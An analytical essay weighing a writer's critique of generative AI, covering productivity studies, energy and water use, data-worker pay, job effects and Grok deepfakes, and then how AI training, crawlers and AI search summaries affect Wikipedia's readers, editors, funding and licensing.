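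According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

Part of that gap probably exists because people still have to review and test what AI writes. Some of the code may also be code that nobody needed. A 30 percent rise in releases is a sizable gain if the new releases are as good as the old ones, but the download figures give some reason to doubt that.

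Individual testimony, including White's, is a poor guide to how useful generative AI is. In 2025 the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do tasks with or without AI, assigned at random. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them faster. The study used early-2025 tools, and newer ones may well save time, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is a reason to distrust personal reports that AI helps or that it doesn't.

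### Whether the work needs doing

The third step of White's argument would explain why more output might bring little benefit. She asks of the tasks that language models do well enough, such as meeting summaries, routine reports and emails, "do we even want to be doing these things?" An email may be unnecessary if one person uses AI to write it and another uses AI to read it.

Some of this work is harmful. White notes that spam pages and fake reviews existed long before ChatGPT, because websites rewarded them, and that AI lets people produce more of them faster. Suppose a junk page earns two cents. Nobody will pay a writer five cents for it, but if a model can produce it for a tenth of a cent, a publisher has a reason to make millions. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld had to stop taking submissions in 2023 because it received so many machine-written stories. It later reopened, saying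 it could tell those stories from human ones. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, caution that no one knows how long that will work.

White's question is a good one to ask about office paperwork, but it doesn't undermine her own best examples, which involve tasks that needed doing before AI made them easier. She mentions a programmer who uses speech recognition to subtitle her talks, and people who revise professional messages in a second language.

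### Energy and water

White writes that these models need far more computing power, and so more electricity and water, than a web search or a spellcheck. She gives no figures. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. For someone who sends ten prompts a day, a year's electricity comes to:

10 × 365 × 0.24 = 876 watt-hours

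That is roughly one run of a dishwasher. The water comes to just under a litre.

Coding agents use much more energy. The developer Simon P. Couch estimated that his heavy use of Claude Code was equivalent to 4,400 typical queries a day, as Willison reported in January 2026. Couch compared a day of this use to running a dishwasher once, but it is equivalent to more queries than the person in the example above sends in a year (3,650).

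Google's figure excludes the energy used to train the model and covers only text requests. Because it is a median, it reveals little about the longest and most energy-intensive requests. The water figure includes cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use to generate the electricity.

Small amounts per prompt can also add up to a large total. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and projected that their use would more than double by 2030. Much of that computing is unrelated to AI, though AI drives a large part of the growth. The burden is also uneven. In Virginia, data centres used about a quarter of the state's electricity in 2023. People who live near a data centre can have good reason to vote against it, as many did in November 2026, even if their own prompts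 use almost nothing.

### Data workers and lost jobs

The next cost White raises is "ghost labor", work that seems to be done by a computer but that companies hand to badly paid contractors. The best-known case supports her. Time reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Several workers said the material had traumatized them.

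Some data work now pays well. The start-up Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help train models, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. Those rates don't help the people who screen abusive material, and an industry-wide average would hide the difference between the two groups.

White wonders whether she should pay a person to proofread her newsletter even if she "never intended to hire such a person." If she would never have hired anyone, her use of Claude took nobody's job. But a client who drops a freelancer to use AI does take work away. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations on the platform Upwork got about 2 percent fewer jobs and earned about 5 percent less.

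Studies of AI's effect on ordinary employment have reached different results. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours through 2024. Both could be right, since a fall in entry-level hiring would barely change an average across all workers. Neither study covers the period since coding agents became reliable, so both may understate the effect today.

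### Deepfakes and surveillance

White wrote in 2024 that AI companies were making little effort to stop people from using their tools to deceive, harass and sexually abuse others. A clear example came in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had it make sexualized images of real people and post them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. White pointed out that foreign regulators opened inquiries while American agencies stayed silent, and that xAI held a $200 million Pentagon contract at the time.

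White should not count surveillance among the costs of generative AI. She says in a footnote that by "AI" she mostly means generative AI, but she then includes biased "predictive policing" in the costs and attributes it to "other AI models". Police forces were using such programs years before ChatGPT, and giving up chatbots would not remove them. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that protesting against "AI" as a single thing reinforces the industry's hype, because the term has no coherent meaning. Treating AI as a single thing also distorts the comparison of costs and benefits, since anyone who blames generative AI for the harms of policing software should also credit it with the benefits of every other kind of AI, such as better weather forecasts.

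### Weighing them

White concludes that the benefits of generative AI "seem to pale in comparison to the costs". Such a comparison needs a common measure, and she never names one. She had mocked effective altruists for reducing human problems to equations. Schneier and Sanders think there is no simple way to tell whether the benefits or the costs are larger.

Money is the usual candidate. Brynjolfsson and another economist, Avinash Collis, estimated what generative AI was worth to American users in 2024 by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up for a month. The average was $98. With about 82 million users, that makes:

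$98 × 82,000,000 × 12 ≈ $96 billion a year

The $96 billion is a large benefit for the year in which White called the tools "kind of useful". Mundane tools can be very valuable, though. In *Perhaps The LLM Juice Isn’t Worth The Electrical Squeeze* (2024), which recommended her essay, rwblog guessed that generative AI would matter about as much to the economy as spreadsheets. But the estimate includes whatever people would demand to stop using the tools for emails that nobody reads. It also omits everyone who doesn't use the tools, including a freelancer who lost clients or a woman whose photograph someone gave to Grok. Adding their losses in dollars wouldn't settle whether one person's convenience can make up for another's abuse.

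White has a stronger argument that doesn't require adding up all the costs and benefits. She objects to "exploitation, extraction, and environmental cost" that the industry gets away with because people believe its promises, and some of those harms weren't necessary to produce the benefits. According to Time, OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth a total of about $200,000. Tripling them to pay the workers properly would have cost another $400,000, a trivial sum for a company that was raising billions. Grok could answer questions just as well without undressing strangers in images. Larger benefits don't excuse harms like these, especially since larger profits make them easier to prevent.

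Electricity use and lost jobs are harder to separate from the benefits, because a more useful model will attract more use and can replace more people. The size of the benefits does matter when weighing those harms, and the benefits have grown a great deal since White wrote.

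## Free knowledge and AI training

Some of the most useful text that AI companies train on comes from people who gave it away under free licences. A free licence lets anyone reuse and adapt a work, including commercially, often as long as they give credit. Wikipedia uses a licence from the nonprofit Creative Commons with two main conditions. People who reuse an article must credit it, and people who publish an altered version must release it under the same licence.

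White's *Wait, not like that*, published in March 2025, is about people who release work under a free licence and then dislike a use it allows. For example, a Wikipedia editor might find her article on sale as an e-book, or a photographer might find his wildlife picture in a collection of crypto tokens. More recently, people have learned that AI companies trained on their work. White, who has edited Wikipedia since her teens, finds the reaction understandable but thinks the usual responses to it do more damage than the reuse.

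### Licences and walls

One response is a stricter licence, but White argues that no licence can exclude every unwelcome use and still be free. A ban on commercial use, for example, would also stop a small publisher from printing cheap textbooks. Creators who want to approve each use can keep all their rights, but then only people with the time and bargaining power to negotiate will get permission. A stricter licence may not keep AI companies out either, since they have also trained on fully protected works.

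Another response is to put up a barrier, such as a paywall or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that visitors solve to prove they are human. White had argued against this in a July 2024 note, "Fighting bots is fighting humans". Telling people from programs is hard, so any barrier will let some bots in and keep some people out. Paywalls exclude people who can't pay, and CAPTCHAs exclude some disabled people. White does protect her own sites against attacks that flood them with traffic, so she accepts some blocking but objects to where publishers draw the line. The technologist Ben Werdmuller, replying in a post with the same title, shared her dislike of compulsory registration but thought it fair to turn AI bots away through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. This doesn't inconvenience human readers, although a crawler can ignore the file.

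White asks whether it matters if a child learns from ChatGPT rather than Wikipedia that carbon dioxide traps heat. It doesn't matter for the child, provided the answer is right, but she worries that AI companies will take the work of free knowledge projects "while also bleeding them dry".

### Crawlers and hosting costs

White's account of how this could happen begins with crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in caches, which can answer most human requests cheaply. Crawlers also ask for obscure pages that the caches don't hold, so more of their requests reach the main data centres, as Wikimedia's slides for a 2025 meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body, explain. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but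 at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. Per page view, bots therefore caused about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as people did:

(65 ÷ 35) ÷ (35 ÷ 65) ≈ 3.4

Scraper traffic is more a nuisance to the Wikimedia Foundation than a threat to its survival. The Foundation spent about $3 million of its roughly $178 million in expenses on internet hosting in the financial year 2023–24. Scrapers also take up engineers' time, which is not part of the hosting bill. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) lists a target of halving the time that the Foundation's reliability engineers spend fighting scrapers. The traffic has also come down from its peaks. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) reports that crawlers that identify themselves made 5.9 billion page views in October 2023 and 3.5 billion in March 2026. Bots that don't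 identify themselves peaked at 4.5 billion in September 2025. Together, the two kinds of bots still make up about 35 percent of traffic.

### Missing readers

The loss of readers is more serious. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that human page views across all Wikipedias fell by 8 percent in 2025 and by 11.7 percent in the first five months of 2026. May 2026 had 12.4 billion views, the fewest of any month since current records began in 2015. According to an essay in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, the real human audience is probably smaller still, because filters always miss some bots.

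White blames AI companies that answer questions without pointing back to Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, tested a closely related cause, the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. These do include some links to sources. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until at least 2025. The researchers therefore compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles:

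| Average monthly search visits per article | Dec 2023–Apr 2024 | May–Dec 2024 | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | 0.843 |
| German | 624 | 557 | 0.892 |

English articles received roughly 5.5 percent fewer search visits than if they had followed the German trend (0.843 / 0.892 ≈ 0.945). The same comparison with French gave a 4.8 percent shortfall. Together the results imply about 100 million lost visits a month.

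The effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger, since only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. But German articles lost 11 percent of their search visits without any summaries, so most of the 16 percent drop in English had other causes, possibly including the time of year. The data end in December 2024, before the steepest falls in page views. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the study's measure of referrals.

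Chatbots also seem to draw readers away from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more views after its launch than other articles did. The Foundation blames both social media and AI for the decline, which it expects to continue. It aims to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10 percent by the end of December.

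### Editors and donors

White's next step is that people who never visit Wikipedia won't sign up to edit it or see its appeals for money. The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 estimates that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion monthly readers, 273,000 editors and 7.7 million donors. If editors and donors fell in proportion to page views, an 8 percent drop would mean:

273,000 × 0.08 ≈ 22,000 fewer editors

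7,700,000 × 0.08 = 616,000 fewer donors

Wikipedia is unlikely to lose editors in proportion to readers, because AI most easily replaces quick visits, such as those to check an actor's age, and few of those visitors would have written an article. English Wikipedia's history also suggests that readership and editing are only loosely connected. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) shows that editing peaked around 2007. Readership kept growing for years afterwards.

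The best evidence for White's argument comes from China. After the government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, the economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that contributors outside the block wrote over 40 percent less on average. People apparently write less when they lose their audience. But the block was far more sudden than the present decline, and it removed fellow editors as well as readers.

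Nobody has yet found a comparable effect from AI. Lyu and colleagues saw signs that articles resembling ChatGPT's output also received fewer edits, but the result was inconclusive. Reeves and colleagues compared the pages where editors discuss articles and set policy with the articles themselves. Edits to policy pages fell by 22 percent relative to articles when ChatGPT came out, but the long-term trend didn't change. Because they used article editing as their baseline, they couldn't detect a decline that affected every kind of page equally. They also found that the most active 1 percent of editors do a growing share of the work in most areas, so losing a small number of people could badly hurt Wikipedia.

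There is less evidence on donations. The Foundation's count of donors dates from 2023–24, before most of the fall in page views, so it can't show whether donations have also fallen.

White's last step, the decay of the source, has already begun at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity there fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites where the chatbot was less available. People post on Stack Overflow because they are stuck, and a chatbot can remove that reason for posting. Encyclopedias may be less affected, because few people write articles for them to get an answer they need.

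AI companies need fresh text, so they have an interest in preventing this decay. White says they are "destroying their own food supply". That is true of the companies as a group, but any one company that paid to support Wikipedia would share the benefit with rivals that paid nothing. Each can do better by letting the others pay, which is a reason to prefer binding terms to appeals to self-interest.

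### Fair use

White doesn't want copyright law to set those terms. She wrote that courts may find AI training to be fair use and that "it's probably best" if they do, because she thinks expanding copyright would ultimately harm creators. Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

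Her experience as a freelancer helps explain this. Publishers have often made her sign contracts that stop her from reprinting her own articles. If AI training required a licence, a publisher could also make its writers sign over the right to grant one, and keep the fees. White's notes reproduce a similar argument by another writer, that the companies suing over AI training are themselves "notorious exploiters of creative workers".

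In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool. The Rio Times article *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use is still an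 open question.

Chhabria's reasoning is close to White's fear, since both concern products that displace the work they were built from. Wikipedia would still be poorly suited to bring such a case, because it has no sales to lose and the copyright in its articles belongs to the many people who wrote them.

Some critics say AI companies are already breaking free licences by failing to give credit. That depends largely on fair use. A licence grants permission on conditions, and someone who doesn't need permission doesn't have to meet them. If training is fair use, the companies owe Wikipedia's editors no credit for it. They could still be liable when a model reproduces long passages, but anyone may restate facts in new words. Programmers made a similar complaint in a lawsuit against GitHub over Copilot. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of their claims but let the claim for breach of open-source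 licences proceed.

White calls such copyright claims "murky" and would rather not depend on them. But the ruling she hopes for would weaken the only legal duty to give credit, and she thinks credit leads readers back to Wikipedia.

### Paid access, signals and bargaining

Her most practical remedy is Wikimedia Enterprise, a service the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2021 to sell companies fast, reliable access to its data. The articles are free, so customers, the first of which was Google, pay for delivery. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation now charges companies like Google and Meta while slowing down certain scrapers. In January 2026 the Foundation also named Amazon and Microsoft as customers. Enterprise brought in about $3.4 million in 2023–24, less than 2 percent of the Foundation's revenue. Newer contracts have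 probably raised that, and the Foundation plans to move more commercial bots onto the service in 2026–27.

A company has little reason to pay if it can download everything just as easily for free, so Enterprise works best when the Foundation restricts heavy users of the free route. This is compatible with White's note about bots, because a limit on volume is much less harmful than a CAPTCHA. A program may request thousands of pages a minute, which no human reader does. Scrapers can get around the limit by spreading their requests over many addresses, which is harder to stop without inconveniencing people.

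Payment doesn't restore lost readers, so the Foundation published guidelines this year on how to credit its content and wants at least four companies to feature that content prominently with proper credit. Internet Policy Review's *Mining the commons* goes further than White, proposing use-based levies and long-term obligations for large users and arguing that donations and occasional corporate generosity are too fragile a basis for Wikipedia.

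White also mentions preference signals, which let creators tell AI companies on what terms they may use a work. Creative Commons published a draft in June 2025. Every signal in the draft asks for credit, and some also ask the company to support the creator, contribute to the commons or keep its model open. White largely agrees that companies can ignore a signal as easily as they ignore robots.txt. She has tried something similar, putting her website about crypto disasters under a free licence while asking crypto projects not to use it. She doesn't believe that "simply asking AI companies nicely" will work, but says she'll be very interested if Creative Commons finds a way for people to enforce their preferences.

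White proposes collective bargaining with companies that ignore the rules, using labour and contract law to secure payment, credit and reinvestment in the commons. She points out that unions have won such terms before. Hollywood's screenwriters, for instance, obtained limits on the use of AI after their 2023 strike. But the screenwriters could stop working, and the studios had a legal duty to negotiate with their union. US labour law gives volunteers no right to such negotiations, and freelancers who agree on a common price can break antitrust law. AI companies can also keep using a Wikipedia editor's articles after the editor quits.

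Wikipedia's editors can have power when they act together. In 2012 they closed the English edition for a day to protest two anti-piracy bills, and Congress shelved both. In routine negotiations, though, the Wikimedia Foundation is much better placed than its volunteers because it controls the servers. A photographer with a personal website has no union and no servers that AI companies depend on.

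### Authors who want to refuse

Money and credit also don't satisfy people who object to the use itself. The photographer in White's example dislikes seeing his picture on an environmentally destructive blockchain, and a share of the proceeds wouldn't change that. In February 2026, Sarah Hinchliff Pearson of Creative Commons, quoted by Tarkowski and Valdelli, doubted that the incentives to share can outweigh people's economic, moral and safety concerns.

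White advises creators who want that much control to keep all their rights. But by her own account, AI companies train on such works anyway, and she hopes courts will let them. An author who follows her advice and still wants to keep a work out of training can only stop publishing or put the work behind the kind of wall she opposes. She also says people need legal and technical tools to enforce their preferences, but a contract binds only the companies that sign it.

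Under a 2019 European directive, copyright holders can opt out of commercial text and data mining with a machine-readable notice while leaving the page open to everyone. A similar rule in the United States would let the photographer refuse without a paywall, but it would require stronger copyright, which White thinks would end up hurting creators.
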